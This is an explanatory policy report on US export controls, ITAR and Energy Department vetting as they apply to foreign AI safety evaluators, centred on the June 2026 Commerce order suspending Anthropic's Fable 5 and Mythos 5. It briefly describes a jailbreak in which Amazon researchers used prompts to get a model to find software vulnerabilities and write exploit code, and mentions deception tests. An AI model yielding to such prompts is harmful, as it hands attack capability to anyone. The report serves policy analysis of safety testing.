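The rule left out models whose weights were already public, and closed models less capable than the best public one. One of BIS's reasons was that small independent groups use open models to study safety.

Most foreign staff at AI companies would have been unaffected, because the rule exempted deemed exports to employees of organisations headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. But WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the exemption covered only "permanent regular employees". A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American evaluation nonprofit would have qualified, while a Chinese doctoral student visiting it for a summer might have needed a licence, which BIS would by default have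 refused.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO knew of no formal steps to rescind the original rule. However, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that in February 2026 BIS had sent the White House a final rule that would rescind parts of the original, and had withdrawn that final rule about two weeks later.

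A company that lets a foreign researcher handle weights today therefore relies on a policy of non-enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue some of today's exports. Pillsbury also thinks companies could argue that they relied on the government's announcement, which makes a prosecution seem unlikely. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to give outsiders less than the full weights.

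### Use over a network

A researcher who types prompts into a model on the company's servers doesn't receive the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. The AI Diffusion Rule followed the same approach and put no new limits on access through apps or programming interfaces.

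On that reading, a company could let a foreign evaluator in California test an unreleased model through its interface without a licence for the access itself. The same would apply if she worked from Bangalore, unless sanctions or restrictions on particular users applied. This covers much of the safety research that outsiders do, but not studies that require the company's source code or a copy of the weights.

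The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would change this by letting BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. However, in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Commerce treated access itself as requiring a licence.

### When the answer is the export

The third possibility is that a model's output needs a licence even though the model and its use do not. An article in Just Security argues that output can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. If a company may not show a foreign employee a technical document, it would be odd if she could lawfully get the same information by asking the company's model. BIS has not settled the question with general guidance, and the article urges the government to publish a framework.

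Ordinary users will rarely have this problem, because few people ask how to build weapons and released models are supposed to refuse those who do. When a model does discuss dangerous chemistry, it often repeats textbook material, which the exclusion for published information covers.

Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities deliberately ask for forbidden information, often from an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, mainly to learn whether the model can go beyond what is already public. Their colleagues must then read the answer, compare it with one prepared by an expert, and discuss whether it would work. Each of these steps could release controlled technology to a foreign member of the team. The expert's answer could be controlled even if the model's answer is entirely wrong.

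A team can't be sure in advance whether it needs a licence. If the model gives useless answers, there may be nothing to control. If it gives a workable method that nobody has published, the release happens as soon as a foreign tester reads it. The problem is therefore most likely to arise in the tests that find the most serious dangers.

### The arms rules look further back

The State Department runs a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List, along with the technical data needed to make or use them. Almost every export under ITAR needs a licence, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020). The rules also cover teaching a foreign person how to design or develop a listed item, even if the teaching is only spoken. They could therefore apply to an American chemist who explains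 to a foreign teammate why a model's weapon design would work.

The two sets of rules also treat nationality differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. If an evaluator in Seattle on a visa is a former Chinese citizen who became Canadian, a release to her is an export to Canada under the Commerce Department's rules, but to both Canada and China under the State Department's.

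The State Department has a general policy of refusing ITAR licences for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An AI company may not know until the model answers whether the output falls under the Commerce rules or ITAR. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons evaluations, while still letting them use the models for other work.

Section 126.18 of ITAR is more flexible, but it applies only to organisations abroad. It lets a foreign company that the State Department has already approved to receive technical data share it with employees from other countries without a separate licence for each. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but each employee must either hold a clearance from the host country's government or pass a check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing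 contact with their nationals or business ties.

Commerce has a similar provision for foreign organisations that may already receive the technology. The employer must get a non-disclosure agreement from each employee, screen her contacts and keep the records for at least five years. The provision covers only permanent and regular employees, so a visiting researcher may again be left out. If an employee has substantive contacts in an arms-embargoed country, the employer must presume that she raises a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise.

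A British evaluator could therefore clear a Chinese engineer for some technology by examining her contacts, while an American company would need a licence to show her the same technology. Examining her contacts is fairer than judging her by her passport alone, but regular calls to family in the country she left could count against her, as they can in a clearance decision. The test helps her most if her ties to that country have weakened.

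### A control plan for three evaluators

American companies usually use a technology control plan to comply with these rules. The BIS FAQs list six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends adapting the plan for AI by logging users' prompts and the model's outputs. A conventional plan tracks who opens a stored file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

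Suppose an American nonprofit has eight weeks to test an unreleased model for deception, cyber skills and knowledge of chemical weapons. All three evaluators work in its Boston office. Priya is an Indian citizen with a green card. Daniel, a former Chinese citizen, is now a Canadian citizen on a work visa. Lin is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The nonprofit's lawyers think the cyber tests could produce technology on the Commerce list, and the chemical tests could produce technical data under ITAR.

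| Work | Priya | Daniel | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception tests, with normal safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber tests, with reduced safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the technology needs no licence for Canada or an exception applies | Only with a licence |
| Chemical weapons tests, with reduced safeguards | Yes | No | No |

Priya's green card lets her do everything under both sets of rules. Daniel's old citizenship makes no difference to the cyber tests but keeps him out of the chemical ones. Lin could join the cyber tests if BIS approved her, but the nonprofit can't count on approval within eight weeks.

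The nonprofit's director shows management commitment by signing the plan and naming an official who can stop any test. Priya runs the chemical tests in a separate room, since a remark across an open office could be a release. The evaluators have separate accounts, and the accounts for the chemical tests store every answer in a folder that only Priya can open. The nonprofit checks each person's immigration status and compares their name with government lists of restricted people. Because all three use an unreleased model, it also asks about foreign contacts. It uses these checks to assign tasks, not to make hiring decisions, which are also subject to anti-discrimination law. The evaluators practise what to do if an answer contains something they shouldn't see. Every week, the official who can stop tests compares the logs with the access list.

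In the third week, Lin is testing whether the model will lie about its instructions when it unexpectedly gives her details of a weapon. She stops, tells the official and doesn't describe the answer to Daniel. The official seals the record and asks the lawyers whether the information was controlled and whether to report it to the government. If it was controlled, it has already been released to Lin, although following the plan prevented a second release to Daniel.

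The plan also affects the quality of the science. Priya has nobody on the team to check her judgement of the chemical answers. If Lin is the team's only chemist, the nonprofit must either find another or have someone less qualified grade the answers.

### Whether plans are enough

Just Security makes a good case that companies can handle most foreign staff through such plans instead of excluding them. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades. Most employees at an AI company never need controlled information, so the company can limit serious restrictions to a few roles. It would check most staff's immigration status and check their names against restricted lists, review the contacts of those who test unreleased models, and save its most thorough vetting for people who can move weights or disable safeguards.

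The article relies on long experience in other industries and doesn't measure how often those plans fail. It also recognises that AI is a harder case, since a model can generate new information on request. Logs can record a release but can't undo it. A company could hold back each answer until a US citizen or green-card holder had read it, but this would slow tests that involve thousands of prompts.

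Outside researchers are also harder to fit into a plan than employees. An evaluator from a small nonprofit may use the developer's model on her own organisation's computers and discuss the results with a university colleague. The developer can log her prompts but has no record of that conversation, so the nonprofit and the university need compatible rules. A large company can pay lawyers to arrange this, but a three-person nonprofit may find it cheaper to give the work to someone with an American passport, even when the law would allow a foreign colleague to do it.

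Even a good plan cannot replace a licence when the law requires one. A plan works best when a company knows what the government controls and can keep a few people away from it. The June 2026 order covered two entire models, so Anthropic had no smaller part to restrict.

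## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The controls lasted 18 days. This was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

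### Eighteen days

The order grew out of research at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

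Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

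Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans in the United States, but it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all users that evening. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship, and a business customer may have hundreds of employees using one account.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

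On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

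| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12–26 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26–30 June | Still off; foreign persons still needed a licence | Open again to approved US organisations; their foreign staff and Anthropic's needed no licence |
| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Open to approved US organisations; talks continued about other partners, including foreign ones |

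For four days under the second letter, a Chinese engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over when the rest of its Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, although the law no longer required a licence.

### Were green-card holders covered?

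Accounts of the order differ on whom it covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the phrase "any foreign national", which many news reports repeated. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* included "non-citizen Anthropic employees" among those covered. Under either description, a green-card holder would have needed a licence.

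Lutnick's first letter did not cover green-card holders. It used the term "foreign person", and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, confirms that the letter relied on the export regulations' definition, which excludes green-card holders but includes organisations incorporated abroad. His second letter used the wider term "foreign national", but this could not harm green-card holders because the letter was granting an exemption.

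The distinction made no difference to customers, because Anthropic had cut off access for all of them. It could have mattered for employees, whose immigration status Anthropic knows, but it is unclear whether staff who were citizens or permanent residents kept working with the models.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, but other officials later did. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "refused". New Kerala (2026) quoted Sacks as adding that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation, so it was "difficult to fathom" how the company could call this jailbreak not serious. A senior White House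 official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which consisted of "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities, and it doubted that any company could make its safeguards perfect. It argued that if regulators across the industry recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, this "would essentially halt all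 new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order "does not adhere to those principles". It also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

Anthropic has published more evidence for its side. It reported that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get most of the capabilities described in the Amazon report from other models. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own behalf, and the NSA's judgement seems to have covered more than the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the Commerce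 Department's testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The NSA and the centre may have disagreed, or they may have assessed different things.

A jailbreak is also a strange reason for a nationality rule, since it works just as well for an American, and foreign espionage is a better reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that an organisation had gained access to Mythos and that officials worried about China, but Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it got access. China might use such access to find flaws in American software, or for distillation, which means training another model to imitate Mythos using its answers.

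But the controls on Fable 5 ended because of a better classifier and promises to the government about early access and information sharing, neither of which concerns who the users are. Together with Sacks's account of the calls, this suggests that officials mainly wanted Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had fixed it, and that export law was the quickest tool they had.

### Two legal grounds and an abandoned lawsuit

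Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had often sent such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

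Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign person, whereas earlier letters had restricted dealings with specific counterparties. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a rule that also covers people from countries the provision doesn't name, such as Canada.

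Lawyers also doubted that Commerce could control the models at all. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. It also treated sending prompts to them as an export, contrary to the advisory opinions on remote use of software. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

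Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, since someone who sends enough prompts can extract much of what a model can do. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code. That is a good argument, but it would be weaker if distilling a model turned out to be much easier than reverse-engineering a program.

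Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. Some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop cyberattack tools. To justify blocking all foreign access on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to prevent such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

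Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and who could decide to restore access. At the July hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered, Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't require one. That may be a sufficient answer for the legal ground in the export regulations, but it does not settle whether Commerce could skip the procedure in the Act.

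Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to throw out the order, which might have led the court to decide some of this. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects.

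Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on these arguments. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce could send a similar letter about another model, and the company receiving it would have no more legal guidance than Anthropic did.

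### Staff, evaluators and defenders

Anthropic's employees spent much of June not knowing why the government had acted. Managers' explanations changed several times, and one worker asked in an internal message, "Does anyone know what to believe?", according to a New York Times report relayed in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*. The number of foreign staff who needed a licence is not public.

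Rozenshtein warned that a control on the model weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The company finished its new classifier before the controls ended, so the order didn't prevent the repair, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it slowed the work.

Just Security cites reporting by The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. Only one outlet reported the proposal and officials never published it, so its details and level of support are uncertain. Ten days after the executive order, Lutnick's letter imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic, unless the company could get a licence for each person.

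In the same month, NSPM-11 listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the help agencies could offer AI companies. Just Security sees this as a way foreign staff could keep working on frontier models, and therefore as a mixed message from an administration that was about to end some of these workers' access.

Outside evaluators had done much of their work before the letter arrived. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Lutnick's requirement applied to every destination, and no exception for safety research or allied governments appears in the published accounts. A British tester who wanted to repeat an experiment after 12 June would therefore have needed an American licence. American testers did not need a licence, but they had no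 access to the model either.

The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were those that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A university group studying deception would not obviously qualify. Most of the reporting covered customers and cybersecurity, so the number of evaluations that stopped in the meantime is unknown. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic did open a new programme for outside security researchers to report possible jailbreaks.

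The loudest protest came from computer security leaders, nearly 150 of whom signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). His claim is overstated, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. But some of the disruption to defenders' work outlasted the order. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which help keep software secure.

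The order led to a complete shutdown within hours because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationality. Eighteen days was far too short to show whether such rules drive foreign researchers away from American companies, since any such effect would appear in hiring and resignations over months or years. It would also be hard to separate from the effects of Anthropic's other dispute with the government, as the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk and was fighting it in court. A company that had checked its users' nationality in advance might have been able to keep serving its American customers, so another order of this kind need not end in a complete shutdown.

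### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, initially limited access to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this sort of government say over access to become permanent.

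RANE, a risk-analysis firm, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's own wording establishes only that the government knew who they were. Neither account mentions a nationality test, but evaluators outside the group had to wait regardless of nationality. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Commerce never sent OpenAI a public order, and the company called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat that makes such requests voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes President Trump, but it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Kessler's testimony supports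 the claim of an implicit threat. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The executive order of 2 June is the standing version of this arrangement. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on frontier releases, but the August framework was still unpublished in November. The White House's September request about Britain's AI Security Institute followed the same informal pattern.

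A safety researcher who wants to become a trusted partner therefore has no public criteria to meet, and she can't find out whether citizenship counts. If officials leave her off a list, she may never learn that they considered her. Someone refused a security clearance at least gets reasons and can appeal.

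## Vetting of foreign researchers at US government laboratories

Officials don't publish their criteria for trusted partners, but the Energy Department publishes its rules for admitting foreign researchers to its 17 national laboratories. The rules are about 40 pages long and cover only unclassified work. Laboratory staff who handle nuclear secrets also need the department's own clearances.

### What the laboratories offer AI testers

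Researchers who want to examine a model's internals or retrain it usually have to run the model themselves, and a large model needs more computing power than most universities can spare. The national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and are getting more AI work. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the order directed the Energy Department to build a combined AI and supercomputing platform for scientific research.

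Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons. AI companies have made agreements to use the expertise of the laboratories' staff. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint study of how well OpenAI's models could help people with biological laboratory work. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, to test what information about nuclear weapons Claude can provide and to build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions.

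### A request under Order 142.3C

The U.S. Department of Energy's current rules are in Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which the department approved on 31 March 2026. The order applies to anyone who is not a US citizen or national. "Access" includes remote access, so an evaluator in Munich who logs in to a laboratory's computers may need approval even if she never visits.

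The order defines a researcher's ties to a country more broadly than export law does. A researcher counts as a national of a country of risk, such as China, if she was born there, is a citizen, or works for or represents an organisation based there. If she has ties to several countries, officials apply the strictest rules. A German citizen who was born in Shanghai and left as a baby counts as German under the Commerce Department's deemed-export rule, but the Energy Department treats her as a national of a country of risk.

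The process starts with a host, a laboratory employee who takes responsibility for the researcher's conduct there. The host must understand the work well enough to notice if the researcher strays from it. A host from a country of risk cannot sponsor anyone from a country on the department's longer list of sensitive countries, so a Chinese scientist at a laboratory can no longer host a Chinese colleague.

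The request must state what information or technology the researcher will use, which part of the site she will enter, what she will do and when. It must also name the Energy Department programme that her access would advance. Someone testing a model's knowledge of reactors can easily name one, but someone studying whether models flatter their users might struggle to.

Most foreign researchers then submit a CV that lists every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years, and sign a statement that it is complete. Researchers with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism fill in a longer questionnaire instead. It asks for:

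- their publications and co-authors, and the journals they have reviewed for in the past ten years
- the contact details of their current supervisor and any recent PhD adviser
- any money from a country of risk's government in the past seven years, including through talent programmes, which recruit scientists on a foreign government's behalf
- any service in such a country's military, intelligence or security agencies, and any close relatives who work for its government

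The laboratory enters all of this in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, a database that only US citizens may use. It also compares the proposed work with the department's science and technology risk matrix, which lists emerging research that the department wants to protect even though neither classification nor export law covers it.

A match matters most for researchers from countries of risk. If the matrix marks the subject as restricted, the request can proceed only if the department's local office agrees. The request then needs a written justification of how the access would benefit the United States. The department's intelligence office runs an enhanced background check with other intelligence agencies, and then an under secretary (one of the department's most senior officials) or a designee decides. Researchers who use certain shared facilities outside the weapons laboratories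 under a standard user agreement are exempt from this extra review but not from the rest of the order.

In an indices check, the department asks other government agencies whether they hold information on the researcher. Anyone from a country of risk, and most people from other sensitive countries, must wait for the check to finish before starting work. The check is also required for access to more tightly guarded areas and for work on sensitive subjects, though in some of these cases the researcher can start before it finishes. Sensitive subjects include export-controlled research and certain information about vulnerabilities in computer systems. If a German evaluator used a model to look for flaws in a laboratory's software, the results might therefore put her in a stricter category than her nationality would.

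The department advises laboratories to enter requests at least 45 days before the start date. In exceptional circumstances, officials can consult a counterintelligence officer instead of waiting for a check to finish, unless the access is for a job. If a researcher from a country of risk wants access to restricted technology, officials must wait 60 days before using this alternative.

Counterintelligence officers advise on requests but don't decide them. The head of the department's local office can approve most requests or delegate that power to the laboratory's director, who may pass it to a member of staff. Whoever decides must be a US citizen. If the laboratory and its counterintelligence officer disagree, the request goes to more senior officials, and eventually to an under secretary if those officials also disagree.

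Approval lasts for up to two years if the researcher is from a sensitive country or if the access involves a sensitive subject or a more tightly guarded area, and for up to four years otherwise. It cannot outlast the researcher's lawful immigration status. If relevant new information emerges, the laboratory has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. The order sets out no appeal for researchers who are refused and doesn't require officials to give them reasons, so they have fewer protections than people refused a security clearance.

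### The bar at the weapons laboratories

Since 15 April 2025, a separate law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories. It also covers nuclear-weapons factories and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion. The law is now section 6222 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*.

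The bar applies only to facilities that directly support the NNSA's work. Congress explained that officials may divide a site used for both weapons work and basic research (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). A Chinese physicist could then, in principle, enter the part of the site used for basic research but not the part used for weapons work.

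The Secretary of Energy can waive the bar for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before she enters:

- Her admission is in the national security interests of the United States.
- Nobody will reveal classified or Restricted Data to her.
- The department has consulted other agencies about how to reduce the risk.
- Her background check found no undisclosed links to the military or intelligence services of a covered country.

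A laboratory would probably use this procedure only for someone it badly wanted. A certificate to Congress would be hard to justify for an outside evaluator planning a two-month test.

The law allows the department to admit green-card holders. Order 142.3C is less clear, because it describes access by "any citizen or agent" of the four countries as "absolutely prohibited" without a waiver and doesn't mention green-card holders. Officials probably intend to follow the law, since the order cites it as the source of the prohibition. In February 2025, Livermore's director also seemed to read the order as allowing green-card holders when she told Congress how many of her laboratory's Chinese citizens did not yet have green cards. But a cautious laboratory could still turn a green-card holder away, because the law doesn't require the department to admit them.

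### Three applications on the same day

Suppose Wei, a Chinese citizen with a green card, wants to spend six months testing whether AI models give dangerous scientific advice. She applies to Livermore and to Lawrence Berkeley, an unclassified laboratory. Lukas, a German citizen who was born in Germany and works for a German university, applies to Berkeley for the same project. The laboratories have all the applicants' documents by Monday 4 January 2027.

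| Application | Must the checks finish first? | Planning estimate | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Livermore | Yes | 45 days | 18 February, if Livermore follows the law's treatment of green-card holders |
| Wei, Berkeley | Yes | 60 days | 5 March |
| Lukas, Berkeley | No | 21 days | 25 January |

Wei's two dates come from different kinds of estimate, so the earlier date for the weapons laboratory doesn't necessarily mean it would be faster. The 45 days is the department's general advice on when to submit a request. The 60 days comes from Berkeley Lab (2026), which bases it on earlier cases and says reviews now take almost that long. Congress has said that background reviews for the weapons laboratories should take no more than 15 days, which would end Wei's on 19 January, but this is a goal rather than a deadline, so Livermore would be unwise to promise her a start date before March.

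If Livermore decided that the order covered green-card holders, Wei would need a waiver. The Secretary can't certify her until her background check is complete. Even if the check were completed on 18 February and the certificate went to Congress the same day, she couldn't enter before 20 March, a Saturday.

The statutory bar doesn't apply at Berkeley, but Wei's green card doesn't exempt her from the order. She needs approval before she starts, and the laboratory doesn't offer expedited reviews for people from sensitive countries. If the risk matrix restricts her subject, she may also need the under secretary's approval, which could take longer than 60 days. She would avoid that step if she only used a shared facility, such as Berkeley's supercomputing centre, under a user agreement. If she became a US citizen, the order would no longer apply to her.

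Lukas can start once the laboratory has processed his request, without waiting for the department's reviews. If he had been born in China, he would have to wait until about 5 March, like Wei. He might not know in advance every country of birth that would cause this wait, because Berkeley shares its copy of the sensitive countries list only with people who have a laboratory email address.

Approval at Berkeley doesn't transfer to Livermore or any other laboratory. Visitors need a new request for each visit, although one request can cover several days within two weeks. If Wei came to Berkeley for a one-day planning meeting in April and returned to present her results in October, her host would have to allow 60 days before each trip. An on-site job interview also counts as a visit, so some groups at Berkeley hold the first interview by video while they wait for approval.

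Some of these delays date from late 2025, when the department began to require certain approvals before foreign researchers got access. Previously, those approvals could come afterwards. Researchers from sensitive countries may therefore miss the start of a fast-moving project even if officials have no concerns about them.

### The campaign for a wider ban

Several Republican senators think the department still admits far too many Chinese researchers. In a letter that the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) published on 23 June, Lee and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave these approximate figures for the 2025 fiscal year:

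| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Number |
|---|---|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment | 2,100 |
| Uses of shared facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

According to the Energy Department's figures, Chinese scientists are a substantial part of the laboratories' workforce. The figures are poor evidence of how much sensitive work those scientists see. A person could appear in more than one row, and the table doesn't separate AI from other sciences. The senators asked how many of these people, if any, had access to export-controlled technology.

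Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult. In fiscal 2023 the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens, more than 8,000 of them from China or Russia. For fiscal 2024, *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, put the number of approved Chinese nationals at about 3,200, excluding green-card holders. Because these totals cover different groups, they do not show that Chinese access fell by more than half.

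Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators cited the 2024 figure in a January 2026 letter asking Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology. They argued that the Genesis Mission, which they called a modern-day Manhattan Project, made the existing access more dangerous because it would concentrate America's best AI work in the laboratories. They also doubted that vetting could solve the problem, writing that the intelligence office had too many applicants to check and that China hides people's links to the Communist Party. They added that even an honest scientist with no such links might later have to tell the Chinese government what she had learned.

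The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act) would write much of this into law. Cotton, Lee and colleagues introduced it in the Senate in March 2025. The sponsors blame Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking it (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). Representative Pat Harrigan prepared a House version in the summer of 2026.

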